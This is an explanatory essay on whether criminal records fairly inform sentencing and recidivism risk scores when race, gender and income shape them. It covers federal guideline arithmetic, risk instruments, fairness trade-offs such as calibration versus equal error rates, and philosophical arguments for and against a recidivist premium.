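# Whether criminal records are a fair input to sentencing and risk prediction when race, gender and income shape them

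## What a criminal record contains and how courts use it

A criminal record is the official history of a person's dealings with police, courts and prisons. In the United States, judges consult it when setting bail and sentences, parole boards when considering release, and probation officers when deciding how closely to supervise someone. The law treats the record as a proper basis for these decisions, but not race, gender or income, even though all three affect who acquires a record.

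Two men plead guilty in federal court to the same moderately serious fraud. The first has served three separate prison terms for theft, each longer than thirteen months, and the second has no record. Federal guidelines advise 51 to 63 months in prison for the first man and 33 to 41 for the second. Most people would accept that difference because the first man offended again after being punished three times. But the sentencing judge can't tell from the records why the second man has none. He may have stolen just as often in a suburb that police rarely patrolled and never been caught, in which case the records exaggerate the difference in what the men did. Or he may never have stolen because his parents paid the rent whenever he lost a job, in which case the records are accurate, but the difference between them began with money.

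### What goes on file, and who had to prove it

A criminal-record variable is any fact about a person's past contact with the criminal justice system that someone uses in a decision. Some of these facts required much more proof than others before they were recorded.

Convictions have the strictest requirements of any entry in a criminal record. A court must find the defendant guilty at trial or accept a plea of guilty or no contest (in which the defendant takes the punishment without admitting the crime). The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Annotated 2025 Chapter 4* (2025), the part of the federal sentencing manual that deals with criminal history, counts only sentences based on such a finding or plea. It includes minor convictions of people who had no lawyer, provided they got no jail time. It also includes convictions that a governor has pardoned for reasons unrelated to innocence, but leaves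 out expunged convictions and those from foreign and tribal courts. Two people with the same past conduct can therefore have different official criminal histories, depending on which court convicted them and what their state allows them to expunge.

A police officer needs only probable cause to make an arrest. In *United States v. Rolando Hernandez* (2011), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit repeated its earlier observation that an arrest alone "is quite consistent with innocence". Arrests add no points under the federal guidelines. Judges were also barred by the manual from going above the recommended range based on an arrest record, but the Commission deleted the section containing that instruction in November 2025. To rely on the conduct behind an arrest, a judge needs evidence that it more likely than not took place, a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

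Time in custody depends on a conviction and on the sentence an earlier judge thought fitting. Supervision violations, meaning breaches of probation or parole conditions, require a finding by a judge or a parole board but no jury or new conviction. They can still change how much an old conviction counts. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Primer on Criminal History* (2026) describes a defendant who had served a year in jail for an earlier offence and then another 180 days for violating probation. The extra days brought the total to more than thirteen months, which raised the old conviction from two criminal history points to three.

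Some prediction tools use age at first arrest or a similar measure, though an arrest does not require proof of guilt. Juvenile history is a particular problem because the quality of its records varies from place to place. The Commission gives this as its reason for counting only some offences committed before age eighteen.

### Points on a grid

Sentencing guidelines turn the record into a number, the criminal history score. Under the federal rules, a prior prison sentence of more than thirteen months adds three points, a shorter one of at least sixty days adds two, and anything less, such as probation or a fine, adds one. These one-point sentences can add no more than four points in total. The rules ignore most prison sentences over thirteen months after fifteen years, and lesser sentences after ten. Points depend on the sentence the earlier judge imposed, so the same theft can add one,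 two or three points under different judges. The U.S. Sentencing Commission chose this measure because states define and label crimes so differently that "felony" and "misdemeanor" are poor guides to how serious an old offence was.

The total places the defendant in one of six categories, which form the columns of a grid. The rows are offence levels, from 1 to 43, and measure the seriousness of the new crime. These four rows come from the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Table* (2025), with ranges in months of imprisonment:

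| Offence level | I (0–1 points) | II (2–3) | III (4–6) | IV (7–9) | V (10–12) | VI (13 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10–16 | 12–18 | 15–21 | 21–27 | 27–33 | 30–37 |
| 18 | 27–33 | 30–37 | 33–41 | 41–51 | 51–63 | 57–71 |
| 20 | 33–41 | 37–46 | 41–51 | 51–63 | 63–78 | 70–87 |
| 28 | 78–97 | 87–108 | 97–121 | 110–137 | 130–162 | 140–175 |

The two men from the fraud case are at level 20. The first man's three prison terms make nine points, which puts him in Category IV, and the minimum of his range is 18 months higher than the other man's. Scholars call this extra punishment the recidivist premium. His range is the same as a first offender's for a crime four levels more serious. If he committed the fraud while on parole, one further point would move him to Category V, where the range is 63 to 78 months. A record raises the minimum proportionally more for less serious crimes.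 At level 12, the minimum in the last column is three times the minimum in the first, while at level 28 it is less than twice.

The gap may be even wider, because since 2023 a defendant with no points can drop two offence levels if the crime involved no violence, no gun and none of several other aggravating features. That would put the second man at 27 to 33 months. According to U.S. Sentencing Commission figures for fiscal 2025, 28.3 per cent of federal defendants, or 17,341 people, received this reduction.

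The usual grid calculation matters little for some repeat offenders. An adult whose new felony is a violent or drug-trafficking crime, and who has two earlier felony convictions of either kind, is classed as a "career offender" and placed in Category VI, usually at a much higher offence level. If the new crime is a drug offence with a forty-year maximum, the range starts at 262 months before any credit for pleading guilty.

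These ranges are advisory, so judges can depart from them. The figures are current. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Options* (2026) explains that the existing table moved into a new guideline on 1 November 2026.

### Scores that predict

The second use of the record is to predict recidivism, or reoffending, which researchers nearly always measure by a new arrest or conviction. A risk instrument is a statistical tool that estimates a person's chance of a future arrest or conviction, and its output is called a risk score. To build one, researchers take a large set of past cases, find which facts were associated with recidivism, and give each fact a weight. Stevenson and Cox (2026) report in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* that more than 1,000 US counties use such tools for bail and pretrial detention, and at least twenty-seven states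 use them for sentencing. Officials also use them to set the level of probation supervision and to decide where to place prisoners.

The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, is a bail tool built almost entirely from the record. It uses nine factors, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works*. Two are the defendant's age and whether the current charge is violent. The other seven are a pending charge, prior misdemeanour, felony and violent convictions, missed court dates in the past two years, older missed dates, and any past sentence to jail or prison. Different combinations of these factors predict a missed court date, a new arrest and a new arrest for violence. The first two predictions are scored from 1 to 6, and the third is a yes-or-no flag. Each locality writes its own table matching scores to conditions of release.

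The PSA requires less proof than the federal guidelines. It counts pending charges, which are unproven, and missed court dates even if the prosecutor later dropped the case, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022). In the *PSA Scoring Grids* published by NACDL, the American association of criminal defence lawyers, a pending charge adds three points to the new-arrest score and a prior felony conviction adds one, though a conviction that led to prison also scores under the incarceration factor. Pending charges count for more because a bail judge wants to know what will happen in the next few months, and an open case may be a better guide to that than an old conviction. But the outcome the tool predicts is also an arrest, so police decisions affect both the evidence and the outcome.

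Other instruments use much more than the criminal record. Slobogin's *Principles of Risk Assessment* (2018) describes three of the more than 200 in existence. The HCR-20 covers age at first violent incident and past failures under supervision, alongside employment problems and mental illness. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide includes misconduct at elementary school. The Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool (OxRec) uses male sex, low disposable income and neighbourhood deprivation. In its initial validation study, about 60 per cent of the people rated high risk committed a violent offence within two years, against less than 10 per cent of those rated low risk. Slobogin regards this performance as state of the art, although about four in ten people rated high risk did not commit a violent offence in that period.

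### Where prediction came from

Statistical prediction entered criminal justice through parole. In 1923 Sam Warner, a professor at the University of Oregon, compared men who had succeeded and failed on parole from a Massachusetts reformatory, and concluded that none of the sixty-odd facts on file would help the parole board. Hornell Hart, a child-welfare researcher in Iowa, replied the same year that proper statistics could halve the rate of violations, and proposed giving every prisoner a "prognostic score". Ernest Burgess, a Chicago sociologist, built a working version in 1928 from twenty-one equally weighted factors, and Illinois prisons adopted it within a few years. Stevenson and Cox argue that this work grew out of eugenic criminology, the belief that most crime comes from people with inborn defects whom the state should confine indefinitely. Prediction offered a way to tell them from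 the "normals" who could go home. The evidence of eugenic influence is strongest for Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck, the Harvard couple who led the other early research group and wrote openly of "inadequate biologic equipment". The evidence for Burgess is more circumstantial. He belonged to the American Eugenics Society and considered factors such as "mental age", but most of his work concerned the social causes of crime. Some of these tools openly used race. Clark Tibbitts, who had worked on Burgess's study, scored being Black as an unfavourable mark. Stevenson and Cox say it would be a fallacy to assume that such origins condemn today's instruments. They worry, however, that a label like "high risk" still invites people to see danger as a fixed trait, when it may owe more to a person's circumstances.

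### Some terms

Designers have since removed race from the inputs, but many of the remaining ones correlate with it. Arguments about those inputs rely on a few terms that are easy to confuse.

Legal factors are those the law allows a court to base a sentence on, such as the offence or the criminal record, and extralegal factors are those it does not, such as race. Congress has told the Sentencing Commission to keep its guidelines neutral on race, sex and socioeconomic status. A factor can predict recidivism without being a legal factor. The Commission acknowledges that age and drug abuse are highly correlated with recidivism, but it kept both out of the criminal history score "for policy reasons". Developers of risk instruments differ on which factors to use. The leaflet *The Public Safety Assessment* lists gender, income and home address among the factors the PSA excludes, while OxRec uses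 versions of all three.

A proxy is a variable that predicts an outcome only because it stands in for another variable. If home address predicts missed court dates only because people in some districts have no car, address is a proxy for car ownership, and a court that knew who had a car would learn nothing more from the address. Many writers use the word more loosely, for anything that correlates with race. Under the strict definition, prior convictions are not a proxy for race if they still predict rearrest when white defendants and Black defendants are each analyzed separately.

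A mediator is a variable through which one thing affects another. Suppose a man who cannot afford bail pleads guilty so that he can go home, and years later a judge gives him a longer sentence because of that conviction. His income affected the later sentence through his criminal record, so the record is a mediator. Researchers have found that criminal records also mediate some of the racial difference in sentences. A mediator can also be a good predictor in its own right, so showing that the record predicts recidivism does not answer the complaint that race, gender and income shape it.

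Calibration means that a given risk score corresponds to the same rate of recidivism in every group. If 40 per cent of both the women and the men who score 5 are arrested again, the tool is calibrated by gender at that score. If 25 per cent of the women and 40 per cent of the men are arrested again, a judge who reads a 5 the same way for everyone will overestimate the danger that the women pose.

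A rule has a disparate impact when it burdens one group more heavily than another without mentioning the group. Suppose a guideline adds points for past jail terms, and 40% of defendants in one group have served a jail term, compared with 20% in another. The guideline will raise sentences for twice the share of defendants in the first group, even if every judge applies it perfectly.

### The question

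There are five seriously defended views on whether it is fair for a court to lengthen a sentence, or raise a risk score, because of a record that race, gender and income helped to shape. The most traditional is that the record should count, because a person who offends again is more to blame or more dangerous than a first-time offender. Some philosophers and lawyers hold instead that a sentence, once served, is the full punishment for that crime, and that a later court should add nothing for it. A third view draws on the legal theorist Deborah Hellman's idea of compounding injustice. It holds that if an earlier injustice helped to give someone a record, a court that treats that person more harshly because of the record makes the injustice worse. Others would keep using the record but correct for how police and courts produced it, for example by giving less weight to arrests that come from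 heavy patrolling. The last group would leave the record and the score as they are but change what a high score leads to, so that it brings treatment or help with housing more often than incarceration.

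## Why equal treatment of equal records leaves group differences in place

A rule that adds prison time for long criminal records has a disparate impact if such records are more common in one group than in another, even when every judge gives people with equal records equal sentences.

Suppose a court sentences 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B for the same offence. In A, 600 people have long records and 400 have short ones. In B, 300 have long records and 700 have short ones. Judges in both groups' cases give 24 months for a long record and 12 for a short one. The average sentence is then 19.2 months in A and 15.6 in B, a gap of 3.6 months, even though people with the same record get the same sentence.

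The gap has a simple formula. Everyone serves at least 12 months, so those months drop out of the comparison. What remains is the recidivist premium, the extra 12 months that 60 per cent of A and 30 per cent of B receive:

gap between the averages = months added for a long record × difference in the shares with long records

In this example, the formula gives 12 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 3.6. It is exact for two levels of record. For the six columns of the federal grid, one would multiply each column's sentence by the difference between the two groups' shares in that column and add the results.

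A more serious offence widens the gap only if the extra time for a record also grows. If the sentences were 60 and 72 months, A's average would still be 3.6 months higher. In the federal grid, the extra time does grow. The minimum sentence in the last column is 20 months above the minimum in the first at offence level 12, and 62 months above it at level 28. The same difference in records can therefore produce a gap about three times as large for the more serious crime.

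### What it costs to close the gap

A sentencing court can't change who already has a record, so it can close the gap between the two groups only by changing the sentences. It could ignore the record, treat the groups differently, or reduce the extra time a record adds. The table gives all sentences in months.

| Rule | Long record, A | Long record, B | Short record, both groups | Average, A | Average, B | Gap |
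|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 24 | 24 | 12 | 19.2 | 15.6 | 3.6 |
| Ignore the record | 17.4 | 17.4 | 17.4 | 17.4 | 17.4 | 0 |
| Cut long-record sentences in A only | 18 | 24 | 12 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 0 |
| Halve the premium | 18 | 18 | 12 | 15.6 | 13.8 | 1.8 |

If the court ignores the record but keeps total prison time the same, everyone gets 17.4 months. The 900 people with long records serve 6.6 months less than before, and the 1,100 with short records serve 5.4 months more, including 400 from A, the group with the higher average to begin with. The court could avoid lengthening anyone's sentence by giving everyone 12 months, which would cut total prison time by 31 per cent. Either way, someone with a long record gets the same sentence as someone with a short one, which is unacceptable to anyone who thinks repeat offenders are more to blame or more dangerous.

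Cutting long-record sentences in A to 18 months brings A's average down to B's, and people with long records still serve more time than people with short ones in both groups. But two people with the same offence and the same long record now serve 18 months in A and 24 in B, solely because of their group. If the groups are races, the court is openly sentencing by race. The change also does nothing for the 400 people in A with short records, who were never treated worse than anyone in B. Raising B's average to A's 19.2 months instead would be harsher, since each of the 300 people in B with long records would have to serve 36 months.

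Halving the premium for a long record keeps the rule the same for both groups and halves the gap between them. Every month the court adds for a long record widens the gap by 0.3 months, so closing it completely would require removing the premium. But if the extra year prevented crimes, some of those crimes will now happen, and if repeat offenders deserved the extra year, they will now serve only half of it.

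### What a regression shows

Real courts seldom follow a rule this simple, so researchers have to infer how courts decide from the sentences they impose. They usually use regression, a statistical method that estimates how much an outcome changes with one factor while others stay fixed. A regression on the 2,000 cases that includes both group and record gives a starting point of 12 months, adds 12 for a long record, and adds nothing for belonging to A. If the researcher leaves the record out, the starting point is 15.6 months and belonging to A adds 3.6.

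Both calculations are correct, so a defence lawyer and a prosecutor could each accurately cite a different result. The calculation that includes the record compares people in A with people in B who have the same record, while the one that leaves it out compares everyone in A with everyone in B.

Omitted-variable bias arises when a researcher testing for discrimination leaves out something the decision-maker properly took into account, so that a fair decision looks discriminatory. The opposite error, included-variable bias, arises when the researcher controls for something that should not have affected the decision, which hides the disparity it caused. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) takes the second term from the legal scholar Ian Ayres.

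Ayres's example is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971. The company required a high-school diploma for promotion, which ruled out a large share of its Black employees, and the Court found that the diploma had little to do with doing the job. A regression that controlled for diplomas would have made the racial gap look smaller, even though the employees were challenging the diploma rule itself.

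Whether researchers should control for a criminal record depends on whether it is more like the diploma at Duke Power or a borrower's payment history, which a bank has good reason to check. If courts are right to count the record, leaving it out creates omitted-variable bias and the 3.6-month gap is misleading. If they are wrong to count it, controlling for it creates included-variable bias and hides a real disparity. Researchers can't determine which is true from the 2,000 cases, because the data show what judges did, not what they had good reason to do.

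Jung and colleagues offer a way around the problem for decisions with one clear purpose. They studied 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011 and examined which ones led to a frisk for weapons. They first used everything on file, including race, to estimate each person's chance of carrying a weapon. Then they compared how often officers frisked people of different races who had the same estimated chance. Finally, they tested how much a factor missing from the files could change the result.

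Officers frisked 44 per cent of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57 per cent of the Black ones and 58 per cent of the Hispanic ones. The odds of being frisked (the chance of a frisk divided by the chance of none) were about 1.7 times as high for Black and Hispanic pedestrians as for white ones. This ratio fell to 1.2 after controlling for everything the officers wrote down, but rose to about 2 after controlling only for the chance of a weapon. The results differ because officers often recorded things like "furtive movements", which correlate with race but barely help predict whether someone is armed. An ordinary regression adjusts for such notes as if they were good reasons for a frisk, while the risk-adjusted version counts them only as far as they help predict a weapon.

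The team also built an artificial data set in which race played no direct part in the decision to frisk. The ordinary regression correctly showed almost no difference between Black and white pedestrians with the same recorded details. But the odds of being frisked were still 1.6 times as high for Black pedestrians as for white pedestrians who were equally likely to be armed. As in the two-group example, a rule that didn't use race produced a gap, and the gap disappeared when the analysis controlled for the rule's inputs.

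If researchers applied this method to sentencing, a record could justify a gap only to the extent that it predicted reoffending. All 3.6 months would be unjustified if long records predicted nothing, but the whole gap would be justified if they predicted enough reoffending to warrant a year in prison. This assumes that risk is the only good reason to count a record. Jung and colleagues chose to study frisks partly because frisks have a clear purpose and officers record whether they found a weapon. A judge who adds a year because a repeat offender is more to blame isn't predicting reoffending, so no estimate of risk could show that the judge is wrong.

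### Choosing what to hold fixed

The same choice comes up when researchers ask whether race causes a decision. Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, uses the example of a prosecutor who reads an arrest file and decides whether to bring charges. A researcher could compare the prosecutor's response to a Black and a white arrestee with the same neighbourhood and prior record, or give each arrestee a neighbourhood and record typical of their own racial group. Leavitt proves that both comparisons give proper causal effects and that a single randomised experiment can measure either one, although many social scientists accept only the matched comparison as causal. For groups A and B, the matched comparison gives a difference of zero, and the comparison using typical records gives 3.6 months.

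The choice of which features to hold fixed can change a finding. When Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on Spanish-language campaigning, Hispanic voters showed no preference for a Hispanic candidate in the matched comparison but a clear preference in the unmatched one. Leavitt argues that this choice is substantive and often moral, but that the estimation that follows is not.

Health care researchers openly choose which differences between groups to hold fixed. In 2002 the US Institute of Medicine defined racial disparities in the quality of care to exclude differences due to patients' clinical needs or preferences. As Leavitt describes, researchers who apply this standard hold health fixed and let income differ between the groups as it does in life. They therefore count it as a disparity if Black patients get less treatment because they are poorer, but not if they get less because they are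 healthier. In a study of sentencing, almost everyone would hold the seriousness of the offence fixed, like health. People disagree about whether to hold the criminal record fixed too, or let it differ as income does.

Economists make a related distinction between direct discrimination, which comes from group identity itself, and systemic discrimination, which affects a decision indirectly. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2022) gives the example of an employer who applies one hiring rule to everyone, but whose Black applicants have worse criminal records because of discrimination in policing. By this definition, there is no direct discrimination against group A. How much of the 3.6 months is systemic discrimination depends on how much of the difference in records comes from biased enforcement rather than a difference in conduct.

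### Conditional and unconditional parity

Computer scientists have turned the two comparisons into formal tests. Unconditional parity, also called statistical or demographic parity, requires the same average outcome in every group. Conditional parity requires it only among people who are alike on certain "legitimate" factors. In an example from *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017), conditional parity requires a court to detain Black and white defendants at equal rates when they have the same number of prior convictions.

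The original rule for groups A and B meets conditional parity but fails unconditional parity by 3.6 months. The rule that gives 18 months in A and 24 in B meets unconditional parity but fails conditional parity. No rule that keeps a premium can meet both. Conditional parity requires the same sentence for the same record in both groups, so the gap between them equals the premium times 0.3. That gap is zero only if the premium is zero.

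*On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning* (Ritov, Sun and Zhao, 2017) gives a real case in which the tests disagree. In 1973 the graduate division at Berkeley admitted 44 per cent of the men who applied and 35 per cent of the women. Women tended to apply to departments that rejected most applicants, and once researchers accounted for department, they found a small bias in favour of women. Ritov and colleagues argue that every claim of discrimination depends on a similar choice about which factors to account for. A woman who complains that her firm pays her less than men in the same position has implicitly accepted that it may pay people in other positions differently.

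The effect of conditional parity depends on which factors count as legitimate. Ritov and colleagues point out that if the list includes a stand-in for race, such as a driver's zip code in a segregated city, an insurer can pass the test while charging minority neighbourhoods more. Corbett-Davies and colleagues concede that it is hard to find legitimate factors that don't correlate with race at all, and that conditional parity may not reduce racial disparities. According to *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), decision-makers can also game the test if they choose the list themselves, so domain experts or law officers should choose it. Legislatures don't always specify the factors. California's Racial Justice Act lets defendants compare their treatment with that of "similarly situated" people of other races, but Sutton (2025) notes in *Data, Disparities, and Discrimination* that it gives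 little guidance on who those people are.

### The same conflict in risk scores

Replacing fixed sentences with a risk score doesn't remove the problem. ProPublica reported in 2016 that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS, a commercial risk instrument, rated Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The developer of COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017) proved in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that both claims could be true, and that such a conflict is unavoidable when groups reoffend at different rates.

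The proof uses four quantities:

- The base rate, p, is the share of a group who reoffend.
- The predictive value, PPV, is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend.
- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of people who don't reoffend whom the instrument nevertheless rated high risk.
- The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of people who do reoffend whom it rated low risk.

Chouldechova's identity connects them:

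FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders rated high risk, and it can be derived from the other rates. If a share p of a group reoffends, the instrument correctly rates p × (1 − FNR) of the whole group as high risk, where FNR is the false negative rate. For each correct high-risk rating there are (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken ones, where PPV is the positive predictive value. Multiplying these two quantities gives the share of the whole group mistakenly rated high risk, and dividing that by 1 − p gives the false positive rate.

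Suppose an instrument rates people with long records as high risk and everyone else as low risk. In both groups, 60 per cent of people with long records reoffend and 30 per cent of people with short records do, so the instrument is perfectly calibrated.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, reoffend | 360 | 180 |
| High risk, do not reoffend | 240 | 120 |
| Low risk, reoffend | 120 | 210 |
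| Low risk, do not reoffend | 280 | 490 |
| Base rate | 48% | 39% |
| Predictive value | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 46% | 20% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 54% |

People rated high-risk are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, but among people who don't reoffend, those in A are more than twice as likely to be rated high-risk. If the rating adds 12 months to a sentence, people in A who don't reoffend serve 3.2 months more on average than those in B. Chouldechova shows that this difference equals the added penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. This is the formula from the start of this section, with high-risk ratings in place of long records.

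No adjustment can make the predictive value and both error rates equal in A and B here unless the instrument never wrongly rates anyone as high risk, and no instrument comes close to that. With a predictive value of 60 per cent in each group, the identity implies that the false positive rate is 0.62 times the share of reoffenders rated as high risk in A, and 0.43 times that share in B. If that share is the same in both groups, the false positive rates must differ.

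In the COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended within two years. Chouldechova calculates that equalising the false positive rates while keeping the predictive value equal would require the instrument to miss about 70 per cent of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend. Chouldechova thinks it may be better, at least in some cases, to let the predictive values differ, for instance by setting a different cutoff for each group. A "high risk" label would then imply a different likelihood of reoffending for Black defendants than for white defendants.

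Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue that separate cutoffs also reduce public safety. They prove that if the aim is to prevent as much violent crime as possible for a given cost of detention, the best policy detains everyone above a single level of risk. Equalizing detention rates or false positive rates generally requires a different cutoff for each race. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, reply that the usual estimates of this loss are based on how accurately a model predicts rearrests, which reflect racial bias in enforcement as well as crime. A fairer model might predict rearrest less accurately without being any worse at predicting violent crime.

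Their objection is that the difference in base rates may not be real. It doesn't affect the identity, which holds for any outcome. But if the two groups commit crimes at the same rate and police catch a larger share of offenders in one of them, the identity allows both equal predictive values and equal error rates for crime, though still not for arrests. Chouldechova raises the same concern about the Broward data.

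### What the arithmetic can't settle

If a long record adds prison time and long records are more common in one group than another, no court can treat equal records equally and also give the groups equal average prison time. If base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, no score can have equal predictive values and also equal error rates of both kinds. The proofs of these results assume nothing about prejudice, and better data or software would not change them. They also don't determine which of the two goals a court should give up.

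These figures can't show whether the gap is fair, because the arithmetic would be the same if the variable were something other than a criminal record. Suppose groups A and B were men and women, and the 24-month sentences went to people who had broken someone's jaw and the 12-month sentences to people who had only shoved someone. If 60 per cent of the men and 30 per cent of the women had broken a jaw, men would serve 3.6 months more on average, and few people would call that unjust. If the longer sentences went instead to people from poor neighbourhoods, with the same percentages, the gap would again be 3.6 months and a regression that controlled for neighbourhood would show no disparity, but hardly anyone would defend the rule. Jung and colleagues make a similar point about redlining, the practice of refusing mortgages in minority neighbourhoods, where controlling for neighbourhood would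 hide the discrimination completely.

Neither a gap in the averages nor a zero in the regression therefore settles whether a rule is fair. Defenders of the premium have to show that a record resembles the broken jaw more than the neighbourhood, which requires an argument about blame, danger or desert. Critics, for their part, can't say that the court treated a man in A with a long record worse than a man in B with the same record. The man in A can argue that his record should not have added a year to his sentence, but so can the 300 people in B who got the same extra year. To show that people in A have a grievance that people in B lack, critics would have to point to something the court never looked at, such as how the people in A came by their records.

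## The case for counting the record

Defenders of the recidivist premium, the extra punishment given to repeat offenders, think a criminal record resembles a victim's broken jaw because both result from what the defendant did. Nearly every legal system counts a defendant's record, and Brand's *Character and Repeat-Offender Sentencing* (2022) names Western Australia as the only possible exception. Judges in England and Wales must treat a relevant previous conviction as aggravating whenever they think it reasonable to do so, according to the Sentencing Council's *SA1 Previous convictions* (2019). The commentary to the US federal sentencing guidelines gives as one reason that someone with a record "is more culpable than a first offender and thus deserving of greater punishment".

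Retributivists, who hold that a punishment should match what the offender deserves, have found it hard to explain why prior convictions should increase a sentence. A burglary does the same harm whether it is the burglar's first or fifth, and a repeat burglar has already served sentences for the earlier ones. Their explanations support increases of very different sizes.

### A first offence as a lapse

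Von Hirsch (1981), in *Desert and Previous Convictions in Sentencing*, starts from how people blame each other in ordinary life. Someone whose colleagues catch him in a dishonest act for the first time may say he doesn't know what got into him. He admits the act was wrong but asks them to think less badly of him because it was out of character. The plea makes sense because people blame the person as well as the act. It gets weaker each time he repeats the act, and eventually his colleagues stop accepting it.

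Punishment also expresses blame. Von Hirsch argues that a first offender therefore deserves less than the full sentence for the crime and should lose this reduction over the next few convictions. Scholars call this the progressive loss of mitigation. One reason for the leniency is that people who usually control themselves sometimes fail, and such a lapse deserves some tolerance. Another is that blame gives wrongdoers a chance to reconsider, and others should assume they will do so until they show otherwise.

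The legal scholar George Fletcher objected that punishing repeat offenses more harshly treats them as defiance, as a parent might treat a child's disobedience. Von Hirsch replied that friends reproach each other more sharply for repeated selfishness, although neither has authority over the other. His argument doesn't depend on prediction either, since a first offender who seems likely to reoffend gets the same sentence reduction as one who doesn't.

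Strictly speaking, this view doesn't support a premium for repeat offenders. They get the full sentence for the new crime, and first offenders get less. Von Hirsch doesn't say exactly how many convictions should end the reduction, but he thinks a modest number is enough and later ones should add nothing. He cites guidelines proposed in Pennsylvania in 1980, which stopped adding points for the number of prior felonies after the fourth. Convictions should matter less as they age, and someone with a record of petty crimes can still plead that a serious one was out of character. Only convictions count, so an engineer whose employers have repeatedly fired him for lying is still a first offender when a court first convicts him of fraud, because his other lies are none of the state's business.

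This account also offers an answer to critics such as the legal scholar Mirko Bagaric, who argue that a premium punishes people twice for the same offence. On von Hirsch's view, repeat offenders only lose a discount. Another critic, Richard Singer, thought this was wordplay, because giving first offenders less means giving repeat offenders more. Von Hirsch proposes comparing the sentences with those of an imaginary system that ignores records. Under the rule that gave 12 months for a short record and 24 for a long one, people with short records got a discount if the crime alone deserved 24 months, and nobody was punished twice. If the crime deserved 12, the extra year was punishment for the record and the objection succeeds.

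Von Hirsch concedes that there is no agreed measure of what a crime deserves, so a legislature can't answer the objection just by calling its lower sentences discounts. The average sentences of groups A and B also remain 3.6 months apart whatever the lower sentences are called.

### Knowing better the second time

Roberts (2008) argues in *Punishing Persistence* that a prior conviction makes the offender more culpable for the new crime, which could justify a harsher sentence. As Brand explains it, people who have been convicted and sentenced understand better than first offenders that what they are doing is criminal. Roberts compares them to people who plan a crime, whom courts blame more than people who act on impulse.

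Brand reports that Roberts and the legal scholar Richard Frase support a discount for first offenders, followed by a premium that makes up no more than half of the total sentence, so a record could at most double a sentence. Roberts also thinks no assault should bring a longer sentence than a rape, however culpable the assailant and even if the rapist is a first offender.

Most people already know that burglary is a crime, which is a difficulty for this argument. Von Hirsch made a similar argument in 1976, writing that a first conviction brings the law's condemnation home to the offender "dramatically and personally". By 1981 he considered this insufficient, noting that first offenders ought to know already that they are doing wrong. The argument also works better for the second conviction than for later ones, because a person who has been to court five times has little left to learn from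 a sixth appearance.

### Failing to change course

Lee (2008), in *Recidivism as Omission*, treats the premium as punishment for something the offender failed to do after the earlier conviction. How people organise their lives is normally not the state's business, but Lee argues that a conviction creates a closer relationship between offender and state, and with it a duty to arrange one's life to avoid further crime. Suppose a man commits burglaries only when he has been drinking with certain friends. After his first conviction he has a duty to stay away from them, and if he burgles again after a night with them, he is to blame for both the burglary and ignoring that duty.

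This answers the charge of double punishment more directly, because the failure came after the first conviction and no court has yet punished it. The philosopher Richard Dagger builds on it in *Play Fair with Recidivists* (2012), arguing that reoffending is itself a kind of crime because criminal law is a cooperative practice.

According to Brand, Lee thinks the premium for a record should never exceed the sentence for the new crime, so a record could at most double the sentence. Lee also opposes three-strikes laws, which impose very long sentences for a third felony. But it is unclear why the premium should stop at that point. Von Hirsch had already warned against punishing people for breaking secondary duties such as good citizenship, because a state could call such a duty very important and use it to justify severe sentences for repeated petty crimes.

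Brand's main objection is that a court can't tell from a new crime whether the offender tried to change and failed or never tried. A man who moved away from his old friends, found a job, lost it and then stole again has the same record as a man who made no effort. If the court punishes both for failing to try, it treats the first man unfairly, because he did try.

### Character

Many people believe that repeat offenders have worse characters. Most scholars reject this as a basis for punishment, because courts are supposed to punish people for what they do, not for their character. Brand thinks they dismissed the idea too quickly and sets out a more careful version.

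On this argument, punishment should depend partly on how culpable someone is for the crime. Traits such as callousness or greed can make a person more culpable when they contribute to the crime. If a record is evidence that an offender has such a trait, it is also evidence that the offender deserves more punishment for the new crime. Traits that played no part in the new crime are irrelevant, so the court isn't judging the defendant's whole character.

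Brand compares two forty-year-old burglars, one with fourteen previous burglary convictions and the other with none. Everyone agrees that the first has done more wrong and deserves more punishment over a lifetime, but courts have already had fourteen chances to impose that punishment. A premium for the record is justified only if the first burglar is more to blame for the fifteenth burglary than the second is for the only one.

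Brand finds the argument logically valid but doubts its factual premises. In many psychological experiments, small differences in the situation, such as whether people were in a hurry, affected behaviour more than differences between the people did. If crime works the same way, a long record may show more about someone's circumstances than about their character. The most promising candidate in criminology for a trait that explains crime is low self-control, which Michael Gottfredson and Travis Hirschi consider the main cause. They describe it as a lack of restraint rather than a desire to offend, and trace much of it to childhood. It also damages the lives of those who have it, and Brand suggests that in severe cases it may look more like an illness that excuses the offender than a vice that makes the offence worse.

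Researchers could test the argument by scoring burglars' life histories without knowing how many burglaries each had committed, then checking whether those who had committed more had worse traits. Without such evidence, Brand has "no confidence" that the argument supports any premium in practice, or even a discount for first offenders. Strong evidence could support a large premium, perhaps as large as some in the United States.

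### The limits and actual sentences

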